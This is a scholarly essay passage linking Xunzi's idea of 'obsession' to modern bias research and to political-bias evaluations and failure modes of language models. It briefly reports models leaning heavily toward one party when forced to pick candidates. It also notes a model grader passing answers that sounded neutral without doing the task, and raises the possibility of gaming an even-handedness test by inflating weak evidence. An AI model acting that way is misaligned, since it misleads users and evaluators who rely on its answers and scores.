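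Xunzi is right that people need a human standard, since they have to choose and Heaven will not choose for them. But it doesn't follow that any school has a standard that leaves nothing out. Zhuangzi gives a reason to doubt this in his remarks about Zhao Wen, a famous lute player. He says that Zhao plays the lute when there is completion and loss, and does not play when there is neither. The usual explanation is that playing some notes leaves others silent, so only an unplayed lute leaves nothing out. Rites also leave things out. Three years of mourning, for example, give grief its due but take time away from farming.

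A wider view is still worth having, even if it is incomplete. Perkins describes a river god in the *Zhuangzi* who thinks, during the autumn floods, that all the beauty in the world is his, until he flows down to the sea. He still can't see everything, since the sea is small beside the sky, but he stops being pleased with himself and becomes willing to learn. Xunzi wanted students to go through something like this while they were looking for the Way. Once they had found it, he told them to stop looking, which would leave them no way to notice that their view was still limited.

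## Obsession beside modern accounts of bias

Xunzi and his rivals agreed that people judge one-sidedly, but none had a dependable way for people to tell when they were doing it. Modern philosophers and psychologists study the same problem under the name of bias. Some use the word for a systematic departure from a standard, some for the predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts, and some for a fault of character. Obsession overlaps with all of these but matches none exactly.

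### Departure from a standard

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), argues that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A review in *Public Discourse* (2023) illustrates this with the example of a criminal court. A court that reaches some wrong verdicts because of faulty evidence or honest misjudgement is not biased if its mistakes have no pattern. It is biased if its mistakes lean one way because the judge believes that defendants from one racial group are probably guilty.

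If Xunzi is right about Mozi, then Mozi was biased in Kelly's sense, because he consistently undervalued music and funerals, and Kelly's definition requires only a systematic departure from a standard. A reviewer of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this definition is too broad. Somebody who always mispronounces a certain word, or always makes the same slip in long division, meets it, but nobody would call him biased. Kelly discusses these cases himself and replies that he is giving an explication, which captures the important idea near a word's ordinary meaning and may differ from normal usage in marginal cases.

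Xunzi's formula excludes these cases because it requires something seen as well as something missed, and a person who mispronounces a word is usually not blinded by anything. The reviewer's best counterexample is a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker when a defender fouls him by moving sideways into his path. The referee does this to both teams equally often, so the reviewer calls him incompetent but not biased. If he made the mistake because he watched the player with the ball and never looked at the defender's feet, he would be obsessed in Xunzi's sense, even though he favours neither team.

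Xunzi also grants that the person is right about something, which gives a critic a place to start. Fraser and Cui make the related point that, for Xunzi, even failed activity brings people into contact with the real world, so they get repeated chances to correct their mistakes.

But some biases contain hardly any truth. Kishore (2024), also reviewing Kelly's book, describes an Uber driver in the United States who accepts bookings from everybody except black women. It is hard to name a real consideration that this man sees too well, so calling him obsessed would credit him with an insight he seems to lack.

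Kelly also connects bias with broken symmetry, meaning a failure to treat like cases alike. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, apply this idea to AI and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". On this definition some biases are harmless or even necessary. For example, a program should give more medical resources to patients at higher risk, even though this treats patients unequally. Waters and Honenberger think a bias is unacceptable when it makes a system represent something less accurately, shares out resources unfairly, or breaks a valid rule of procedure such as the rules of logic. One bias can do several of these at once. In their example, a food charity has promised to rank requests by need and then by distance, but it breaks this rule, and is probably unfair too, by putting requests from certain places last however great the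 need.

Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against recognising any neutral sense of "bias", and Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). If Berker is right, Waters and Honenberger could still call the harmless cases asymmetries and keep the rest of their scheme.

Their scheme suits Xunzi's scale quite well, since both allow for unequal results, but it doesn't specify which similarities matter. A Mohist who judges a funeral and a banquet by their cost is treating like cases alike if cost is the relevant similarity. Anyone who wants a language model to treat opposed requests equally also has to decide which similarities matter.

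### Mental shortcuts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in a 1974 paper that people judge probabilities and quantities by shortcuts that usually work but cause predictable errors. Their opening example was that the more sharply people see an object, the nearer it seems. Sharpness is generally a good guide to distance, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. Xunzi's ox on the plain, which looks like a sheep from the mountain, is a similar case, because the viewer also relies on a real clue in conditions where it misleads.

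One of their experiments shows something close to obsession. They gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly picked at random from a group of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse, but both gave nearly the same answers. They had judged by how much the sketch resembled a typical engineer and had ignored the proportions, which statisticians call the base rate. Xunzi might have said that the sketch kept them from seeing the proportions.

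Xunzi neglects base rates himself. He describes obsessed kings who lost their dynasties, such as Jie, and clear-minded ones who founded them, but he does not count the obsessed kings who died peacefully on the throne or the attentive ones who were unlucky. Without those cases, a reader cannot tell how much obsession raised a king's risk of losing his dynasty.

*Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* describes a class of errors in which the first information a person meets steers what they attend to next. For example, people who have imagined an outcome later judge it more likely than people who have not. Imagining it brings related memories to mind and makes memories of other outcomes harder to reach, so they rely on a narrow sample of the evidence. This is a fairly literal version of Xunzi's claim that whatever occupies the mind covers the rest.

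The shortcuts can also mislead someone within seconds, while a scholar's obsession grows over years. They are often worth using. Waters and Honenberger describe someone who gives an image-recognition task to the language model he usually uses for translation, although a program trained on images would be more accurate. They accept that his habit may be justified if it saves enough time or energy. Xunzi makes a similar allowance when he tells students to stop somewhere because life is short, but he never considers that a narrow view might sometimes be good enough.

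### A fault of character

Mang treats obsession as an epistemic vice, drawing on the work of the philosopher Quassim Cassam, who studies traits such as closed-mindedness that get in the way of knowledge. In a 2025 conference paper, Mang adds that a person with this vice is not necessarily morally to blame.

The vice account fits Xunzi's scholars better than the other two do. A scholar's obsession is a settled condition, which he makes worse by the company he chooses and by avoiding criticism. The mental shortcut account does not explain why he avoids criticism, because people are not afraid to hear criticism of a shortcut such as the way they judge distances in fog.

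Mang's point about blame relates to a wider dispute, which Klijnman (2025), in *Maintaining Reprehensibility for Epistemic Vice*, traces to the philosopher Heather Battaly. Her example is a committed feminist who gives women's testimony too little credit because of a prejudice she does not know she has. Some philosophers think a trait can be a vice even if nobody chose it. Battaly argues that this view leaves them with awkward options, including holding people as responsible for mere defects of thinking as for this kind of prejudice.

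Xunzi has the same trouble, since he uses one word for both a minister's hunger for power and the effect of distance on eyesight, and he can hardly blame people equally for both. Mang's "not necessarily" is therefore right, but Xunzi is less forgiving than this suggests. He thinks nobody can force the heart-mind to change its judgement, and he calls a man who settles questions in the dark a fool. It seems fair to excuse a Mohist for what his teachers taught him as a boy. But if someone has pointed out what he is missing and he refuses to listen for fear of what he will hear, he is at least partly to blame.

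Mang also proposes that civic education should teach intellectual virtues that help citizens overcome their obsessions. Xunzi put great trust in education too, but he expected his pupils to come to agree with him.

### Seeing it in other people

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports three surveys in which people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than, respectively, the average American, their classmates in a seminar, and fellow travellers at an airport. The first survey does little to show that people misjudged themselves, since they might really have been less biased than the average American. The seminar survey is better evidence, because the members of a class cannot, on average, be less biased than the class average.

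In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how this bias could have affected their ratings. They still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In a last study, participants took a test and gave self-serving explanations of their results. They thought a peer's self-serving explanation was biased but their own was not.

These experiments support Xunzi's view that misguided people are sincere. They also suggest that the problem is worse, because sincere people can read an accurate account of their fault and still not recognise it in themselves.

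*Biases in ecological research* reports a survey in which scientists rated the risk of bias as much lower in their own studies than in other people's. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists, and twice as large among men as among women. The difference by seniority fits Xunzi's description of a man who grows partial to what he has accumulated. But the survey compared different people rather than following the same people over time, so it does not prove that experience widens the gap.

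Researchers can now measure this blind spot. In one method, from *Bias blind spot*, a person reads descriptions of fourteen biases and rates, from 1 to 7, how far the average American shows each one and how far she does. The score is the average difference between the two ratings. Someone who gives the average American 5 and herself 3 on every item scores 2. The score measures how she sees herself, not how biased she is, so a person with a high score might occasionally be right that she is less biased than average. Xunzi had no measure of either. He could name what covered Mozi's view, but he could not say how much it covered or whether a given student was improving.

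Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, also found in three large studies that people saw more bias in others than in themselves, especially if they believed strongly that biases exist. Reading "Jiebi" may therefore not make people fairer, since a reader might become convinced that obsession is everywhere and then find it mostly in his opponents. The gap faded, however, when participants predicted other people's thoughts and behaviour at the same time as their own. Xunzi instead condemned six rivals and then judged Confucius separately and favourably.

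Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons for the blind spot, besides people's general wish to think well of themselves. People look inside themselves for signs of bias, although bias mostly works unconsciously. They also take their own perceptions for reality, so they conclude that anyone who sees things differently is biased. Kelly goes further on both points. According to Kishore, Kelly argues that introspection is itself a biased method, since it misses real biases more often than it reports false ones. He also thinks that charges of bias depend on the standard of the person who makes them. On this view, a Mohist and a Confucian can each reasonably call the other biased without being vain.

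Kelly nevertheless thinks it matters who is in fact unbiased. He speculates that people with accurate views will judge other people and sources well and so become more accurate, while biased people will trust the wrong sources and get worse. This closely resembles Xunzi's account of how rulers choose advisers. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies by imagining a man, Truenorth, who has a reliable compass in his head but no evidence of it. His friends blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times, but nobody tells him. If he believes he is pointing north, he is correct, but the reviewer thinks his belief is no more rational than a lucky guess. Confucius may likewise have judged correctly, but Xunzi's readers could only know this by checking the results.

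### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have also tested remedies. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people do not consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They credited the observation to Francis Bacon, who lived some eighteen centuries after Xunzi. Their two experiments, with 150 participants, examined how people assess new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of somebody's personality.

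In the first experiment, participants read about research on the death penalty. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. This supports Perkins's reading of Xunzi, that a stronger wish to be right does not help much. Considering the opposite is also the kind of symmetry test Kelly has in mind, because it means applying the same standard to both results.

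Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) obtained a similar result with anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to whatever number a person has just heard. Experts in a real-world setting were less affected by a suggested value after they had listed arguments against it. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a smaller benefit in an experiment on choosing suppliers. Among participants who began with a high anchor, those who considered the opposite rated the supplier's cost performance at 5.75 on average, against 6.21 for the rest, and put the chance of using the supplier again at 68 per cent, against 74. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation, and they are significant by the usual test only if one assumes beforehand that the technique could not raise the scores. The ratings for service hardly differed.

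It is also unclear why the technique works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible explanations. People faced with an opposing possibility may just settle halfway between it and their first view, or thinking of alternatives may make them less certain, so that they choose a middle answer. Neither process involves the better weighing that Xunzi's scale is meant to provide. Either would correct someone who had started too far to one side, but would mislead someone whose first answer was extreme and right.

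Correcting the facts is often not enough. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, researchers recorded the opinions of 876 people before they read some misinformation, after they read it, and after its retraction. The misinformation moved 504 of them by at least half a point in its direction. After the retraction, 364 of those 504 people, or 72 per cent, were still at least half a point from where they had started, so in Xunzi's terms their minds were not empty.

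*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports an earlier experiment that compared ways of dealing with such leftovers. In one, participants had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view. In another, the researchers supplied three arguments and asked participants to think about them. The difference would have mattered to Xunzi's king, because a person who has to supply the other side himself can draw only on what he already knows, whereas honest advisers can tell him things he would never have thought of.

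### A trained mind or a good procedure

Xunzi's remedy is a mind trained over years, while the psychologists mostly tested instructions that anyone can follow in a few minutes. Ancient Chinese thinkers had a similar disagreement. O'Neill (2026), in *'Public-mindedness' (gong 公) as an epistemic virtue*, compares the *Xunzi* with the *Shenzi*, the surviving fragments associated with Shen Dao. Both value *gong*, an impartial approach to government that begins from an awareness of how narrow one's own view is, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

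The *Shenzi* advises a ruler to rely on things outside his own mind, such as scales, contracts and written laws. It recommends dividing fields by throwing an instrument, probably a kind of set square, which is no wiser than a person but whose use prevents partiality and resentment. Xunzi answers that if the ruler is fond of crookedness, his officials will exploit this whatever devices he uses. He compares the ruler to the source of a stream, which muddies everything downstream when it is muddy. As O'Neill reads him, *gong* must therefore be a quality of the ruler's mind, which weighs everything he is responsible for without prejudice.

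O'Neill adds that this mind is not especially open, because taking in too many points of view might disturb its stillness. One of his arguments is that a basin of water has edges, which limit what it can reflect. This argument is weak because Xunzi never mentions the edges. His other evidence, that "Jiebi" dismisses rival thinkers briefly and bluntly, is much better.

The experiments give Shen Dao some support. Telling people to be fair reduced bias less than giving them a specific question to ask, and researchers also reduce bias by giving people simple formulas to use in place of their own judgement. But somebody has to choose the question or the formula, so Xunzi's objection still applies. O'Neill suggests a comparison with information technology in government. He takes Shen Dao to support moving judgement into systems, and Xunzi to warn that supposedly objective systems originate with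 people. The warning applies to a language model, which can look like an impartial procedure although people chose its training.

No experiment appears to have tested Xunzi's own remedy, a long education in ritual, music and the classics. A test would have to follow students for years and compare them with similar people who were educated differently. Its questions would also need answers that both Confucians and Mohists accept, since otherwise the students might score well only because they had learned to agree with their examiners.

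## Three standards for models answering contested questions

Companies that test language models for fairness face a similar difficulty, because they need a way of scoring political answers that people on opposite sides will accept. Most of their tests rely on *equal treatment*, a version of Kelly's symmetry that requires a model to handle matching requests from opposed sides in the same way. Some researchers prefer a *full-range answer*, which sets out all the reasonable positions without choosing among them. A third standard, *weighing on the merits*, is closest to Xunzi's scale. Under it, a model gives each consideration the weight its reasons and evidence justify, even if one side ends up with a much stronger case.

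### Equal treatment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests for equal treatment with pairs of prompts on the same topic, written from opposite political sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Some prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a funny story, and others asked what research supports a position.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. For the main score, even-handedness, it checked whether both answers in a pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view and how often models refused.

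Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic considers these four about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

Sonnet 4.5 was therefore grading its own answers along with those of its competitors. As a check, GPT-5 graded a subsample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic concludes that the results do not depend strongly on the choice of grader. But two models may agree because they learned from much the same writing and overlook the same things, which is Zhuangzi's objection to a judge who agrees with both parties. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* does report one difference between the graders, which is that GPT-5 sometimes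 passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Later Claude models have scored slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. In July the company ran the same 1,350 pairs on Claude Opus 5, again with a Claude model as grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that it was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, mainly on requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 had more often written a fuller essay for one side or attached a disclaimer to only one. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 reports a further slight improvement.

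The highest figure is also the hardest to check. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site, reports that Anthropic announced a score of 99 per cent for its three newest models in October. The site could not find the number of pairs or the grader used in that run. It ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of them. A test this small cannot confirm the 99 per cent, since a model that treated only 92 per cent of pairs evenly would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 36.

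OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grades each answer separately. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts for each topic, ranging from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. The grader, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view;
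- amplifying the user's political view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for only one;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Here too the grader was one of the models under test. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The models did well on calm questions and worse on angry ones, and angry liberal prompts affected their answers more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but this figure is low partly because few requests are political.

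Anthropic's test covers one answer to one short prompt, whereas ChatGPT can remember what a user told it in earlier conversations. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) studied the effect of this memory just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts, with memory on and then off. With memory on, the answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the user's own party. ChatGPT almost never told anybody how to vote, and the lean seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. CITP repeated the study a week after the election for *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) and found a slightly smaller lean that might have been due to chance. Both analyses are preliminary,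 but they suggest that a model can pass a test with matched prompts and still give Democrats and Republicans slightly different answers.

Xunzi would approve of equal treatment as a check on partiality. Like the instruction to consider the opposite, it gives the examiner a definite task, in this case comparing two matched answers.

He would also find it too weak, because the grader mostly compares the answers with each other. This catches a model that favours one side but can miss one that is narrow in the same way with everybody. Suppose one user asks for the case for closing a village school and another asks for the case for keeping it open. A model could write two essays of equal length, with equally good evidence and equally many caveats, that discuss only money. It would pass, although it would be as preoccupied with utility as Xunzi says Mozi was.

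Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 per cent of pairs but acknowledged opposing views in only 46 per cent of its answers. Often this was no fault, because the user had asked for a one-sided essay. But only the grader reads both answers in a pair and sees the balance between them. Each user gets one answer, which may cover only one corner of the matter. Newer models do better, at least on Claude's consumer site, where Anthropic found that Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

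### The full-range answer

A model can show every user more than one side of a contested question by presenting all the reasonable answers in a single response. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model "Overton-pluralistic", after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. It distinguishes an Overton-pluralistic model from one that takes on whatever perspective its user requests, and from one whose answers, taken together, match the spread of opinion in a population.

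If asked whether doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives, such a model would explain the arguments for it from the patient's own choice and the relief of pain. It would also explain the belief that life is sacred and the fear that families might pressure elderly relatives. It would not say which side should prevail.

Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested how well models do this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, a 2025 paper. They surveyed about 1,200 Americans on how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. A model's score is the share of distinct viewpoints its answers covered. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, which means that a typical answer left out more than half of the viewpoints. The ratings may also depend on how much space an answer gives to each view, since a person whose view appears as one of five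 may feel less well represented than someone who reads an answer devoted to it.

The companies ask for something similar in their own rules. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where people lack empirical or moral consensus, and to describe each view in terms that its holders would recognise. OpenAI lists one-sided coverage as one of five faults in a model's answers. Their tests are less demanding than the Overton benchmark. Anthropic's grader looks for words such as "however" and "although" and for a plain statement of opposing views, so an answer can pass by mentioning one other view even if there are four.

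A full-range answer sets out the different positions, as Xunzi's sage does, but does not weigh them. A ruler who asked whether to shorten the mourning period and received five well-described positions would know more than before, but his adviser would have withheld the judgement he was there to give.

Applying the standard also requires more judgement than it appears to, because someone has to assess the merits of each position and either include it as reasonable or exclude it. If popularity decides this, the range can be as narrow as the society's own opinions. In Xunzi's time it would have included the Confucians and the Mohists, because both had many followers, but not a good objection to both that nobody had yet raised. Xunzi would probably not have accepted popularity as a test, since he thought most of the debaters of his day were wrong.

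### Weighing on the merits

Both companies have written rules for their models that distinguish settled questions from unsettled ones. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to describe significant views fairly, explain how much support each one has, and give each attention in proportion to that support. But on moral questions where nearly everyone in the world agrees, such as whether slavery is wrong, the model should state the answer and defend it.

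In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the earth, Claude should say so plainly.

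The rules therefore call for weighing factual questions on their merits and giving something nearer to a full-range answer to questions of value. Many contested questions involve both. Whether a country should build nuclear power stations depends partly on what they cost and how often they fail, and partly on how much risk people ought to accept for cleaner air. A model following either set of rules would say which claims about cost are well supported and leave the question of acceptable risk to the user.

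Weighing positions on their merits can conflict with the test for equal treatment. One kind of prompt in Anthropic's test asks for the research behind a position, and the grader looks for a similar strength of evidence in both answers. If the research strongly favours one side, two honest answers will differ in strength, and a grader who applied the instruction strictly would mark the pair down. A model could raise its score by making the weak case look stronger than it is. The test covers 150 topics, and the evidence is unlikely to be evenly divided on all of them.

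Neither company's bias test directly measures whether an answer gave each consideration the right weight, because an examiner would need to know the right weights beforehand. On factual questions, the examiner can use what specialists agree on or, for a forecast, wait for events, but there is no such standard for questions of value.

Models that do give verdicts can diverge widely. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports an October 2026 study in which Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent. They picked the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten. The OpenAI model searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion,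 while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and demanded a name, whereas the ChatGPT app declines to tell people how to vote. This is a fair point about what ordinary users see, but the study is still good evidence that "weigh it on the merits" is not a sufficient instruction, because the two models evidently did not use the same scale. Xunzi would have noticed the searches in particular, since what a judge looks for limits what he can weigh. But the searches may not have caused the choices, because a model that already leaned towards one party might search accordingly.

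Few people ask for such verdicts. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests to say whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published after the election, adds that people were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. People apparently most want help weighing their options in the contests they have heard least about from others.

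Xunzi would like this standard best of the three because it lets some considerations weigh more than others. He would probably object to its reticence. He thought the right length of mourning was as definite a matter as the size of an ox, so he would see little use in a model that can weigh considerations but declines to whenever people disagree about values.

Xunzi's own rule about doubtful observations does support holding back where the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic gives a different reason for holding back. It wants users to form their own judgements, whereas Xunzi wanted the ruler to reach the correct one. The number of people affected is also a practical reason to hold back, one Xunzi never had to consider. A mistake in his scale would have misled the few courts he advised, but a mistake in a popular model's scale pushes millions of people in the same direction at once.

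### Critics of neutrality

All three standards assume that a model can be fair to people who disagree. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a properly trained model must lean left. Companies train their models to be harmless, helpful and honest. He says that harmlessness in practice means preventing hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, and that these are progressive goals. Honesty, he says, means following the best evidence on matters such as climate change and vaccines, and people on the far right reject that evidence more often. He concludes that neutrality is neither feasible nor desirable, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against the training itself.

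A model should not soften a well-supported finding because one party dislikes it, and a tester who counts it as bias when a model reports such a finding plainly is using a bad standard. But this argument from honesty covers only questions that evidence can settle. If a model's answers to those questions lean toward one party, we can't infer from that what it should say about abortion or taxes.

The point about harmlessness is weaker, and Hagendorff himself raises the main objection. He notes that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which current guidelines for training models leave out. If so, the lean comes partly from an omission that the companies could correct. Xunzi would say that the companies were so taken up with harm that they did not know loyalty. As a defender of rank, ritual and inherited custom, he would have noticed at once that those values were missing.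 Including them would mean weighing them before setting them aside, though not necessarily giving them equal weight.

Hagendorff also admits that many of the studies reporting a left-wing lean have poor methods, though he thinks there are too many of them to dismiss. Newer results are mixed. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues before Sweden's parliamentary election. The researchers found no clear preference for any party. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, except Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. OpenAI's model did show a party preference in the Convovo results, but a forced choice between two American parties is a very different task from writing about Swedish schools.

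The political centre varies from place to place, so a model in the middle of Swedish politics might look partisan in Texas. *From Bias to Positionality*, by Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), develops this kind of objection. Like Kelly, they tie bias to a standard, and they add that every charge of bias therefore contains an unstated "relative to". The law can supply the standard when a program decides who gets a loan, but nothing supplies one for general conversation with a language model. They therefore propose describing a model's *positionality*, the position from which it appears to speak. The training data, the raters' choices, the company's instructions and the conversation itself each add a layer to this position in turn. In their view, companies present their models as having no position, although every model has one.

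This is a useful correction when people quote a score without its standard. Murray-Rust and colleagues also want model makers to state the positions involved and take responsibility for them, so that others can contest them. But their claim that nothing supplies a standard is too strong. An answer about a vaccine's safety is accurate or inaccurate, whatever position the answer reflects.

Zhuangzi made a similar argument, that every "this" depends on where someone stands. Xunzi would accept that judging requires a standard and that people often leave theirs unstated. But he would also ask whether a position is right, as he did with Mozi's.

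Jillian Fisher and colleagues take a more practical approach in their 2025 paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They agree that a model cannot be perfectly neutral, because its training data, design and users all introduce some slant. But they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to come closer to it. For example, a model can refuse to answer, present the range of reasonable views, or tell the user plainly which way its answer leans. Each has a drawback. Refusing favours nobody but doesn't help the user, and telling the user about a slant doesn't remove it.

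One proposal applies to the whole market. If companies offer many models with different leanings, the market may be more balanced than any single model, much like the hope in the *Huainanzi* that many partial philosophies would together hold up the umbrella. That works for people who consult several models and compare the answers. Someone who uses only the model he finds most agreeable is like a ruler who chooses advisers who think as he does.

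## Whether models go wrong in the ways Xunzi describes

Comparing the answers of several models helps only if the models go wrong in different ways. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found some of the same faults in models from competing companies, and several of these faults resemble the ones in "Jiebi". The resemblance is only an analogy, since the experimenters were measuring how a program's answers change with what it has read, not testing Xunzi. But Xunzi's formula is that one thing covers another, so a researcher can test a version of it by changing the first thing and seeing how the second changes.

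### Beginning and end

Two of Xunzi's ten sources of obsession are "beginning" and "end", and their nearest equivalent in a model is probably the order in which information arrives. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a wrong guess at the start remains part of the input for later replies.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 tasks, such as writing a short program or solving a school maths problem, into pieces. A second program played the user and revealed one piece per message. In one problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight. The user asks how long he will take, then says that he makes 20 an hour, then that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that has already answered "three hours" must change its answer to five.

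The researchers ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models. Scores averaged 39 per cent lower than when the models received the whole task at once. Models tended to give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in the middle, which comes close to two items on Xunzi's list.

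*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users, unlike real people, never corrected a wrong assumption. It treats an early guess as a reasonable way to move a conversation along, and reports that rewriting the user's messages to make the intention clearer recovered much of the loss. The objection is fair about the size of the loss. But users can correct only the mistakes they notice, and someone who asks about rent control because he knows little about it will not notice many.

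Scores decline similarly on real questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions from actual patients. Between the first question and the third, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 to 59.0, and Claude Haiku's fell by 25 points. Later questions in a thread may be harder, so early commitment need not explain the whole decline.

The size of the loss seems to depend on the task as well as the model. Handa and Azad (2026) report in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* that ten models that could look up documents, including three that Laban and colleagues had tested, lost an average of 11.7 per cent when factual questions arrived in pieces. The fault is common but not inevitable, since Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 of a point. Llama-3.3-70B began 5.1 points ahead of Gemma and ended at about the same level.

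Changing only the order of evidence has smaller effects. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler. Four models changed their stated probability more when the evidence came first. Further training cut the effect by about three quarters in one comparison, and in another it produced a slight preference for later evidence. The second result is a fairly good example of Xunzi's warning that the opposite extreme is no cure.

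In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model's final estimate changed with the order of the data. A standard statistical method reached the same estimate whatever the order, which shows that order does not have to matter.

### Stored knowledge and new text

Researchers can test a model for something like emptiness by giving it a document that contradicts what it learned in training and seeing which of the two its answer follows.

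When a supplied text conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single supplied text between 94 and 100 per cent of the time, however certain their stored knowledge was. The paper also cites earlier work on six models in which irrelevant passages, such as a page on medieval poetry before a question about who directed a film, could make a model abandon an answer it had got right without them. Xunzi saw the opposite fault in the scholars of his day, who held on to what they had already learned.

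*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models kept their stored answers most often, while Google's Gemini behaved more like the freely downloadable models. Models resisted openly false claims fairly well. Plausible but wrong claims about psychology misled them most, and they were least likely to point out that these claims conflicted with their stored knowledge.

On disputed matters, models come closer to Xunzi's description. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text persuades models least about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web documents for each. Larger models moved less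 when they received the documents. This may not be a fault, since a model that already has more good information should move less. The experiment cannot show whether the larger models were right to move less, because the questions have no agreed answers.

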